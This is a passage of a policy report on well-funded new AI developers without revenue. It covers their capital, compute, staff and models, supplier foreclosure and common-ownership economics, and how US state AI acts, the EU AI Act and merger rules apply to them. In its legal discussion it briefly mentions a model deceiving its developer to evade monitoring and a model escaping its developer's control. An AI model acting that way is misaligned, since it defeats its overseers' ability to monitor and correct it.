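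A small share of the capital doesn't rule out a successful challenge. Anthropic was a small company without revenue in 2022. The HHI describes one period and doesn't predict which small firms will grow. It also treats every firm as independent, which is doubtful here. Nvidia is among the main backers of eight of the ten developers, and Alphabet, Google or Alphabet's venture arm GV is among the backers of six. Every developer except Prometheus has therefore received part of its funding from a supplier or competitor that has also invested in Anthropic.

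The ten developers' funding rounds can explain little of the concentration in venture capital, although the pessimistic reading implies that they leave other start-ups short of money. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of venture deals fell by 23 per cent while the total invested reached a record, as Dominguez reported. The ten developers took less than 3 per cent of that total, while OpenAI and Anthropic took almost a third.

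### Compute

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (FutureSearch, 2026) forecasts how much compute six of the new developers will have at the end of 2028. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The last column uses the compute section's estimate that a gigawatt costs $12 billion to $13 billion a year.

| Developer | Median forecast, end of 2028 | Range | Median total capital raised by then | Yearly cost of the median compute |
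|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0.9 GW | 0.15–1.8 GW | $8.8 billion | $10.8–11.7 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | 0.06–1.09 GW | $12.5 billion | $3.5–3.8 billion |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | 0.01–1.15 GW | $6.5 billion | $2.5–2.7 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | 0.025–0.75 GW | $4.5 billion | $1.9–2.1 billion |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | 0.01–0.6 GW | $7.6 billion | $1.4–1.6 billion |
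| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | 0.003–0.21 GW | $2.6 billion | $0.3–0.4 billion |

The six medians add up to about 1.7 gigawatts, just over half of it at Thinking Machines. OpenAI is aiming for ten gigawatts with Stargate, its data-centre programme, so the six together would have about 17 per cent of what one incumbent plans. Even if all six reached the top of their ranges, they would have only 5.6 gigawatts.

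Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, because the median of a total usually differs from the sum of the medians. Suppose three companies each have a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.1 gigawatts and a 40 per cent chance of getting 1 gigawatt. Each median is 0.1 gigawatts, so the medians sum to 0.3. But if the outcomes are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one company gets 1 gigawatt, and the median total is 1.2 gigawatts. If the three companies succeed or fail together, the median total is 0.3 gigawatts.

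FutureSearch's ranges also stretch much further above the median than below it, so 1.7 gigawatts is probably too low. The error is smaller if the companies' fortunes are linked, as is likely because they share many investors. The comparison also uses OpenAI's planned ten gigawatts, and OpenAI may have much less running at the end of 2028. FutureSearch made no forecast for Prometheus, which has raised more than twice as much as any of the six.

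Thinking Machines is forecast to have 0.9 gigawatts of capacity, but running that much for a year would cost more than all the capital FutureSearch expects the company to have raised. The two forecasts are consistent only if the capacity arrives late in 2028, sales grow enormously or somebody else pays. FutureSearch lowered its capital forecasts partly because new developers may receive compute credits that never appear as money raised. If that happens, the newcomers will have more compute than their funding would lead one to expect, but they will owe it to a supplier.

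Many of those suppliers are also competitors. Safe Superintelligence did its early research on Google's chips, Thinking Machines has a Google Cloud contract worth several billion dollars, and Ineffable Intelligence plans to use a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google Cloud. Alphabet is supplying Discovery Loop's compute for its first year. Reflection rents from SpaceX, which has its own AI division. Five of the six developers have obtained compute from a company that develops rival models. The new money buys them capacity they would otherwise lack, as the optimistic reading predicts, but very little of that capacity is independent of the incumbents.

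### Researchers

Most of the best-known new developers began when a senior researcher left an incumbent, which spread knowledge that a few companies had held. The incumbents have regained some of that knowledge by hiring from the new developers. Thinking Machines, for example, lost three co-founders to Meta and OpenAI within four months. A Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Low (2026), *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*, puts some offers from the largest technology companies above $300 million. In September 2025, CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot* compared Meta's salaries and signing bonuses to those of professional athletes.

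One such offer equals 15 per cent of Thinking Machines' $2 billion seed round, so the company could not match many of them in cash, but it can offer shares instead. One per cent of a company valued at $40 billion is worth $400 million on paper, although common shares are usually worth less than the headline price. A high valuation helps a developer recruit, and the developer can lose staff as well as money if the valuation falls.

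People are also still moving to the newcomers. According to FutureSearch, Reflection grew from roughly 60 employees in autumn 2025 to about 230 a year later. FutureSearch's median forecasts imply that by August 2027 the six developers will together employ about 44 people who held senior posts at the three leading laboratories. Reflection would have 14 of them and Safe Superintelligence three. The total is small compared with the incumbents' research staff, but small teams have produced important methods before, and Safe Superintelligence is betting that it can do the same.

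Universities appear to be losing people to both groups. Flapping Airplanes recruits newcomers who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm. When it had 11 employees, one was an 18-year-old still in high school. Its co-founder Ben Spector had taken leave from his doctorate at Stanford. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, told the Journal that turnover was the highest he had seen in a decade of teaching, and he expected it might become harder to train the next generation. This is one professor's impression, and he had raised $50 million for his start-up two months earlier.

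AI researchers were moving into industry long before the new developers existed. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhD graduates in North America who went into industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) reports that after universities lost AI professors between 2004 and 2018, their students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money.

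If the same effect holds today, hiring professors would reduce the number of challengers several years later. But professors in that period often went to large companies, whereas someone who leaves to found a developer creates a challenger at once. No comparable study covers the departures since 2024. An investigator could start one by using public career records to tally where each developer's researchers worked before and where those who left went next.

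### Models

By early December 2026, two of the ten developers had released language models that outsiders could compare directly with the incumbents' models. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, followed by Inkling Small, Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini. Reflection released Beam 1.0.

The most convenient way to compare AI models is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. Version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability). Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Beam, for example, scored 30 when it came out in October but about 17.7 on version 5, according to FutureSearch. Comparing its old score with the 31 that Thinking Machines announced for Inkling 2 Small in November would make the two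 models seem equally good.

| Model | Developer | Score on version 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot AI, China | 46.5 | FutureSearch |
| Inkling 2 Small (open-weight) | Thinking Machines Lab | 30.6 | FutureSearch |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26.0 | Raschka |
| Inkling 2 Mini (open-weight) | Thinking Machines Lab | 20 | Artificial Analysis |
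| Beam 1.0 (open-weight) | Reflection AI | 17.7 | FutureSearch |

The score for OpenAI's model comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page updated after the move to version 5. That score understates the lead because OpenAI has since replaced the model. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Inkling 2 Small thus has little more than half the leaders' score, and Beam less than a third. Index scores can't be compared as ratios the way weights can, so Beam doesn't necessarily do a third as much useful work.

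Thinking Machines has come closer to the leaders among American open-weight models. When the company was 17 months old, its first Inkling model scored 41 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index used in July, three points more than the previous American leader, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three months later, Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model, as Marshall reported. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has also overtaken the flagship model of Mistral, an established European developer with paying customers.

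Leads at the top are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Frequent changes of leader suggest strong competition, but they can happen among the same few companies. In FutureSearch's median forecasts, none of the six newcomers has a frontier model before 2031, although the ranges are very wide.

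Reflection, which develops Beam, is competing mainly on cost. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. Reflection claims that it matches GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on advanced reasoning while using three to four times less compute. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) calls that figure a rough guide, because Reflection's formula leaves out prompt processing and other overheads. Artificial Analysis does list Beam among the fastest models per task, behind only two small OpenAI models, so OpenAI is already competing for customers who want speed.

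The same article gives one of the few public figures for the cost of such a challenge. Reflection used about 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, or 7.1 million chip-hours. At the two prices in the section on compute, that would cost between $23 million and $81 million, which a seed round of the present size could easily cover. The estimate excludes pretraining, failed experiments and salaries. Reflection says scores were still rising when the run ended, so more compute would probably have produced a better model.

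A developer can affect competition without reaching the frontier. Anyone may adapt an open-weight model, so customers who need only moderate ability can use one as an alternative when negotiating with OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments that want AI systems under their own control are another market, and Reflection has joined a US-brokered project of this kind in South Korea, according to The Straits Times. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines is concentrating on letting customers adapt models rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic in tests. But the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and Thinking Machines used data generated by one of them, Kimi K2.5, in the last stage of training Inkling. Among customers looking for a cheaper alternative, Chinese developers put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than the newcomers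 do.

None of this evidence covers Safe Superintelligence or Prometheus, which raised most of the money and have released nothing. They have not yet affected the market for models, unless fear of them has made incumbents move faster, which outsiders cannot measure.

### When a supplier would gain from cutting off a rival

Input foreclosure occurs when a supplier refuses a needed input to some firms, or worsens its terms, to benefit a firm in which it has an interest. The supplier needs the ability to do it, which means that the victims can't easily buy elsewhere. It also needs a reason. Refusing to sell costs it the profit on the lost sales, and in return it receives only its share of what the favoured firm gains. Leaving aside any extra chips the favoured firm buys, refusal pays if:

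s × G > m × L

Here s is the supplier's share of the favoured developer, G is that developer's extra profit, L is the value of the lost sales and m is the supplier's margin on them.

A chip maker with a small shareholding in a developer has much less reason to cut off that developer's rivals than one that owns the developer outright. Suppose a chip maker with a 75 per cent margin refuses to sell $1 billion of chips to a rival, and so loses $750 million of profit. If it owns all of the competing developer, refusing is profitable once that developer gains more than $750 million. If it owns 10 per cent, the developer must gain more than $7.5 billion.

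Refusing an order costs a supplier less in a shortage, because other customers will buy some of the chips. If they would take three quarters of the refused chips at the same price, the lost profit falls to $187.5 million, and a 10 per cent owner needs a gain of only $1.9 billion. If they would take all of them, refusal costs nothing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that demand far exceeded supply, so Nvidia could disadvantage a customer cheaply. Moving a developer back six months in the queue could be enough, without refusing its order, and outsiders would have trouble telling that from an ordinary delay.

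On this reasoning, Google is a greater concern than Nvidia. It owns its Gemini models outright, so it would keep the whole gain from weakening a rival that rents its chips. Yet Google rents chips to Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors, and keeps investing in it. Google evidently gains more from its shares in Anthropic and from renting out chips than it would from refusing, at least when the customer is large and could go to Amazon, Nvidia or AMD. A start-up of 50 people has less to offer Google and fewer alternative suppliers.

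### Influence with a small share

The example so far assumes that the shareholder decides only what its own company does. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish a shareholder's financial interest, which is its share of the firm's profits, from its control, which is its influence over the firm's decisions. The two need not be the same size. A shareholder with 10 per cent of the profits may have no say, or it may have a veto over the next funding round.

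A shareholder with influence but a small stake can have a reason to harm the firm it part-owns. Suppose a chip maker owns 10 per cent of a developer and persuades it to spend $1 billion on chips that it doesn't need and that cost $250 million to make. The chip maker earns $750 million on the sale and bears a tenth of the developer's loss, or $100 million, for a net gain of $650 million. A full owner would bear the whole loss and end up $250 million worse off. Lucent's treatment of Winstar, described in the previous section, was a similar case, although Lucent's influence came from a loan.

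Shares in two competing developers create a different problem. If one shareholder controls developer A and also owns part of developer B, it will count B's losses when it decides how hard A should compete:

weight on B's profit = shareholder's share of B ÷ shareholder's share of A

A controlling shareholder of A that owns 10 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B would give each dollar of B's profit half the weight of a dollar of A's. If A could earn an extra $40 million by launching a product that would reduce B's profit by $100 million, A's other shareholders would want the launch. The controlling shareholder would gain $4 million on A and lose $5 million on B, so it would prefer A to wait. If its stake in B stayed the same, a smaller stake in A would make B's losses matter more to it relative to A's gains.

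O'Brien and Salop use these weights to modify the HHI. If A and B each have half the market, the ordinary HHI is 50² + 50² = 5,000. The shareholder's control of A adds 0.5 × 50 × 50 = 1,250, for a total of 6,250. If the shareholder had no influence over either company, its two shareholdings would add nothing.

Nvidia has financial interests in competing developers. It has large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and has announced that it will put $3 billion into a share offering by Meta. It has also invested $800 million in Reflection, the Financial Times reported in October, as cited in Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). If Nvidia invested all of that in Reflection's 2025 round and the $8 billion valuation was post-money, it had 10 per cent of the company. Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, which compete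 directly with Beam and Inkling. It says it plans to release the first of a new generation in early 2027.

There is much less evidence of control. Murati's special voting rights should protect Thinking Machines from being outvoted, and Nvidia is not publicly known to hold a board seat or veto at any of the ten developers. The modified index can't be calculated for them without more information about control. But a developer that needs Nvidia's chips and its next investment may follow Nvidia's wishes even if Nvidia has no formal rights, and a measure based on voting power would not capture that influence.

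Economists also disagree about how often shared ownership reduces competition in practice. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) used the modified index to study American airlines, which often have the same large investment funds as shareholders. It found fares 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the same industry and found no such effect. Neither result applies easily to Nvidia because, unlike a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies, Nvidia also decides which of the companies it invests in get scarce chips.

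The closest evidence from AI is a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using information that the companies had to provide. The investors obtained shares, some rights to revenue, rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for these developers to switch suppliers and could deprive other developers of compute and skilled engineers.

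The staff described what the contracts allowed but did not measure whether any rival had paid more or received less. Anthropic has since added Nvidia's and AMD's chips to those of its two original partners, which partly contradicts the warning about switching. A developer without Anthropic's revenue and large orders might have to keep to the same terms for much longer.

### Whether a supplier wants many customers

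Nvidia could reply that it earns more when many developers want its chips. It would be in a weak position if three or four giants bought nearly all of them, especially as some of those companies design their own. Funding challengers creates more customers and reduces the giants' power to demand lower prices. By this argument, Nvidia's investments support the optimistic reading, and it would be foolish for Nvidia to cut off a developer.

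Nvidia's conduct partly fits this explanation. It has backed direct competitors at the same time, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted one of them to win. Open-weight developers are particularly useful to Nvidia because everyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. This may explain why Nvidia gives away its own Nemotron models.

But a supplier that wants many customers may still want them to depend on it. Nvidia gains from a developer that competes with OpenAI, and gains more if that developer can't switch to Google's or AMD's chips. Wanting many customers also gives Nvidia a reason to support the group as a whole, but not to treat each member fairly. If chips are scarce, Nvidia may deliver sooner to a developer in which it has invested $5 billion than to one that prefers AMD.

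The talks about Reflection test the argument. In October, five days after the company presented Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia might invest more in it or acquire it. Reuters reported that Nvidia might also hire the staff and license the technology, which could avoid a long regulatory review. The talks were at an early stage, and no deal was publicly known by early December. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* had predicted a year earlier that larger companies might buy promising start-ups that ran short of resources.

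If Nvidia bought Reflection, an independent developer would become part of its chip supplier, and Nemotron would lose a competitor. Nvidia could argue that Reflection was running out of money and that Beam's successors would otherwise never appear. To judge that argument, an official would need to know how much cash Reflection had and what, if anything, other buyers had offered. Nvidia's order book would be the best evidence on the wider question of equal treatment, because it would show whether developers in which Nvidia owns shares paid less for the same chips, or received them sooner, than developers in which it owns none.

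## Checking which rules reach a developer without revenue

Under many laws, a company's revenue determines what the company must do, or whether an authority may review its sale. Revenue is usually a fair guide to size, and officials can check it in the accounts. It is a poor guide to the size of Project Prometheus, which has raised more than $18 billion and sells nothing. Whether a rule reaches such a company depends on what triggers the rule, which may be revenue (European laws call it turnover), the compute used to train a model, or the price of a deal.

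| Rule | Trigger | Result for a developer without revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: basic duties | Training a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Applies |
| The same three acts: heavier duties and fines | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Does not apply, unless an affiliate has the revenue |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations and a place on the EU market | Applies on release; unclear for internal use |
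| EU merger control | EU turnover of at least two of the companies | Misses the deal, unless a member state refers it |
| US merger notification | Deal value above $133.9 million (2026) | Catches most purchases of voting shares, but few hiring deals |
| German merger control | Deal value above €400 million, if turnover is too low | Applies only if the target has substantial operations in Germany |
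| Austrian merger control | Deal value above €200 million, if turnover is too low | Applies only if the target is significantly active in Austria |
| UK merger control | Target's UK turnover, share of supply, or a very large buyer | Can apply if the buyer is large enough |

California's act has applied since January 2026, and the other two state acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Two tests in three state laws

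California's law has two tests, one for the model's training compute and one for the developer's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one, or starts a training run intending to reach that total, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests.

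In the table below, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means only those that also pass the revenue test.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | All | All | All |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
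| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All | Not in the act | All |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
| Register and disclose owners | Not in the act | Large | Large |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Not in the act | Not in the act | Large, from 2028 |
| Main civil penalties | Large, up to $1 million per violation | Large, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Large, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

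A developer without revenue therefore has duties in all three states but faces none of these penalties. If it hid a serious incident, a state attorney general could not fine it under these acts. However, California lets safety staff sue any frontier developer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

The law firm Davis Polk also reads the New York act as reserving the most onerous duties and civil enforcement for large developers. Shorter summaries often leave out the lower tier. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which could lead a developer without revenue to think it has no duties.

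The registration rule would be particularly informative about this group, because it requires a large, privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Safe Superintelligence is exempt under the revenue test. If it had to file, regulators would learn whether Nvidia owns that much of the company.

The result can also depend on who owns the developer, because the revenue of its affiliates counts. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If AMD completes its purchase of World Labs, AMD's sales will count, and World Labs will be "large" as soon as it trains a frontier model. Nvidia's sales don't count for developers in which it has a minority stake, unless the stake gives it control. Prometheus is harder to classify, but if Jeff Bezos controls it, the revenue of other companies he controls, such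 as the rocket maker Blue Origin, would count too.

A company that releases nothing has even fewer duties. The acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Safe Superintelligence could therefore train a frontier model without ever having to publish a report on it. Discovery Loop could probably let a few companies test its model without having to publish one, but not if those companies started using the model in their ordinary work.

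The acts also cover only models trained on "a broad data set". Ineffable Intelligence's lawyers could argue that the acts do not cover a system that learned mainly by trial and error, however much compute it used, because it was not trained on such a data set.

### The EU's lower threshold and its research exclusion

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no revenue test for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

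Reflection's Beam probably lies between the European and American thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in pretraining by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. Beam uses 23 billion parameters at a time. If Reflection trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 7.1 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning would add 2.6 × 10²⁵ if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁴ at a quarter of that speed. The total is then between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵, which reaches the EU's threshold but is well below California's. The EU Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

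The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another clause more broadly excludes research, testing and development before release. A developer can therefore train a model far above the threshold and study it for years without owing the Commission a safety evaluation. If it plans to release the model in the EU, it should notify the Commission before release. According to the Act's recitals (its introductory notes), developers plan their compute in advance and can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

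The harder case is a model that a company never sells but uses every day, for example to write code or design the next model. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties. One could read this as bringing a very large internal model under the Act, although one could also argue that a recital cannot create duties for a model that nobody has placed on the market.

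The second reading fits the Act's binding articles better, though a court could decide otherwise. Because AMI Labs is based in Paris, it would have more reason to worry about internal use than a company that keeps its model and staff in California.

### One training run under four laws

Suppose a developer with no revenue and no affiliates has offices in California, New York, Illinois and Paris. It trains a general language model with exactly 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the run takes:

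10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds = 27.8 million chip-hours

The run costs $89 million at $3.20 per chip-hour and $318 million at $11.46, the two prices in the section on compute. Each of the ten developers has raised enough to pay for it.

**At exactly 10²⁶ operations,** none of the three state acts applies, because each requires more than that number. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so even a little would put the developer over the threshold, and another 1 per cent of compute would cost only about $1 million to $3 million. If the developer had planned the fine-tuning from the start, it would have been a frontier developer in California and New York from the first day of the run.

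After fine-tuning, while the model stays inside the company, the basic state duties apply. The developer must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk and must report critical safety incidents. In California and Illinois, it must also protect safety staff who speak up. Most reportable incidents involve deaths, injuries or enormous losses. But an incident also qualifies, even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That can happen in a company with no customers. The developer needs no safety framework or auditor, and doesn't have to tell any state how it uses the model internally. In the EU, the research exclusion protects the developer, though it's unclear whether it covers daily use in the Paris office.

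**If the company releases the model,** each state requires a short public notice with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The notice does not have to describe any safety tests. The EU Act now applies in full, because the run was ten times its threshold. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with no turnover can be fined at most €15 million, about a thousandth of what Prometheus has raised.

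If sales then rise sharply, the state rules apply after a delay. A developer that earned its first $600 million in 2028 would become "large" on 1 January 2029. By then, it could have trained and used several more powerful models.

### When merger law misses a purchase

Merger rules require companies to notify an authority of certain deals so that it can examine them before they close. The EU's main test for notification requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. A buyer's turnover, however large, can't make up for a target with no sales. An alternative EU test has lower thresholds but also requires turnover on both sides.

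Deal-value thresholds are based on the price of the deal rather than the target's turnover. In the United States, buyers of voting shares worth more than $133.9 million may have to notify the antitrust authorities, and above $535.5 million the size of the two companies no longer matters. Germany and Austria added deal-value tests in 2017 for targets whose turnover was too low for the ordinary rules. The buyer's turnover must still pass certain minimums, which a large technology company easily exceeds.

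AMD's $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs is well above all three values. AMD needs US clearance, but whether it also needs clearance in Germany and Austria depends on how many users, staff or research projects World Labs has there. The deal almost certainly doesn't meet the EU's turnover test, because a company with 70 specialists and one new product is unlikely to sell €250 million a year in Europe.

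Authorities have some ways around these limits. US agencies can challenge an acquisition that harms competition even if the companies didn't have to report it. The European Commission used to accept cases from national authorities that had no power to review the deal themselves, until the Court of Justice ruled against this in September 2024. Countries that can call in small deals for review under their own law may still refer them to the Commission. Italy did so when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

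The UK has a merger test better suited to developers without revenue. Since January 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a link to the country. This applies even if the target has no sales. If Google or Nvidia bought Ineffable Intelligence, which is based in London, the CMA could probably review the deal under this test.

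### Minority stakes

A minority stake may need a US antitrust filing too. Nvidia's purchase of about 4 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $5 billion went through US antitrust review in 2025. But the rules exempt holdings of up to 10 per cent if the buyer is passive, meaning it does not intend to influence the company's decisions.

Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence, for a reported $5 billion, could be above or below 10 per cent because the valuation is undisclosed. In either case, Nvidia would have trouble claiming to be a passive investor, because it agreed to work with the company on its computing platforms. US filings are confidential, so the lack of a public notice doesn't show that Nvidia did not file.

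Buyers can also avoid a filing by taking non-voting shares, at least until they convert them into voting shares. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

German and British authorities can review small stakes that bring influence. Germany's Bundeskartellamt can examine the purchase of 25 per cent of a company, or less if the buyer gains significant influence over how the company competes. Britain's CMA looks for "material influence", which may come from board seats or commercial dependence as well as votes. Low turnover can still end such a review. In September 2024 the CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required and the companies' share of supply was too low. Two months later it found that Google had not acquired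 material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the same partnerships using its power to study industries rather than a merger review. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information, and a year later, in January 2025, it published the staff report described in the previous section. The commissioners agreed to publish the report, but Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, dissented from part of it. The report contained no accusations of lawbreaking and imposed no duties. It is useful to an investigator mainly as a list of contract terms to look for.

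### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger firm hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, and hired most of its team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection carried on as a much smaller business. Because Microsoft bought no shares, the authorities first had to decide whether a merger had taken place.

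The CMA decided in September 2024 that it could review the Inflection deal as a merger, because the team and its know-how, together with the licence, were enough of a business. It then cleared the deal after its first-stage inquiry because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially.

In November 2024, the Bundeskartellamt also treated the deal as a merger and found that it met the €400 million test. But the authority could not review the deal because Inflection had not had substantial operations in Germany. The European Commission had also considered the deal a merger, but it dropped the matter after the September 2024 court ruling, when the countries that had asked it to act withdrew their requests.

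The German decision is the more worrying precedent for an official who wants to review the purchase of a developer without revenue. A deal-value test doesn't depend on turnover, but the requirement for local operations brings back much of the problem, because a laboratory with no customers may have no activity outside the city where its researchers work.

US merger filing rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive licence and job offers usually do not. According to press reports, the FTC began inquiries in 2024 into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's similar deal with Adept, and the Justice Department examined Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed a non-exclusive licence with Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its founder, for a reported $20 billion. FTC chairman Andrew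 Ferguson told Bloomberg the following month that the agency would look at whether companies use hiring deals to avoid merger review. None of these inquiries had led to a public lawsuit by then.

The talks between Nvidia and Reflection reported in the press in October 2026 show how much the form of a deal can matter. If Nvidia bought the company for anything near its last valuation, it would have to file in the United States and wait for clearance. If it hired the staff and took a non-exclusive licence, it might not have to file, even though the same people would end up working for Nvidia.

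### Should revenue be the test?

California legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A California Assembly committee analysis explains that amendments added it to the existing compute test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes made to address opposition to the bill.

New York moved further by amending its act to replace a spending test with California's revenue test. The original act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer could meet that test without revenue. Reflection, for example, would reach the $100 million if it spent two thirds of one month's $150 million rent on training frontier models. The amendment also reduced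 the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

There are good reasons to exempt small firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on the small companies that might challenge OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer without customers also exposes fewer people to its mistakes. Finally, an accountant can verify revenue more easily than an outsider can verify a training run.

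These reasons support an exemption for companies with little money, but a company can have little revenue and still have plenty of money. Suppose a safety framework, an auditor and the staff to run them cost $5 million a year. That is an eighth of a start-up's $40 million budget, but less than 0.03 per cent of what Prometheus has raised. The revenue test exempts both companies. The test also rests on the assumption that harm comes through customers, but the acts list a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and that can happen before release.

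A test based only on compute also has weaknesses. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly as methods improve. Several pre-revenue developers are trying to weaken that link further. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on less data, and Mirendil pretrained a model for under $10 million. If either fully succeeded, its most capable model might never reach 10²⁶ operations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts. They say regulators should use it to decide which models to examine more closely, not which precautions a model needs.

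In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models. They suggest that one trigger could be very large annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence would meet that threshold if it spent $8 billion over three years, and Reflection's rent alone is $1.8 billion a year. Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised $650 million in total, would stay exempt. A spending test has to account for chips received as credit or at a discount, but auditors can value those.

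The best option for this group is probably to keep the compute test and treat a developer as "large" if either its revenue or its yearly spending is high. That would exempt small start-ups but cover rich developers without revenue. It would still miss a breakthrough made on a small budget, so the state would also need a way to designate a particular model as covered after testing it.

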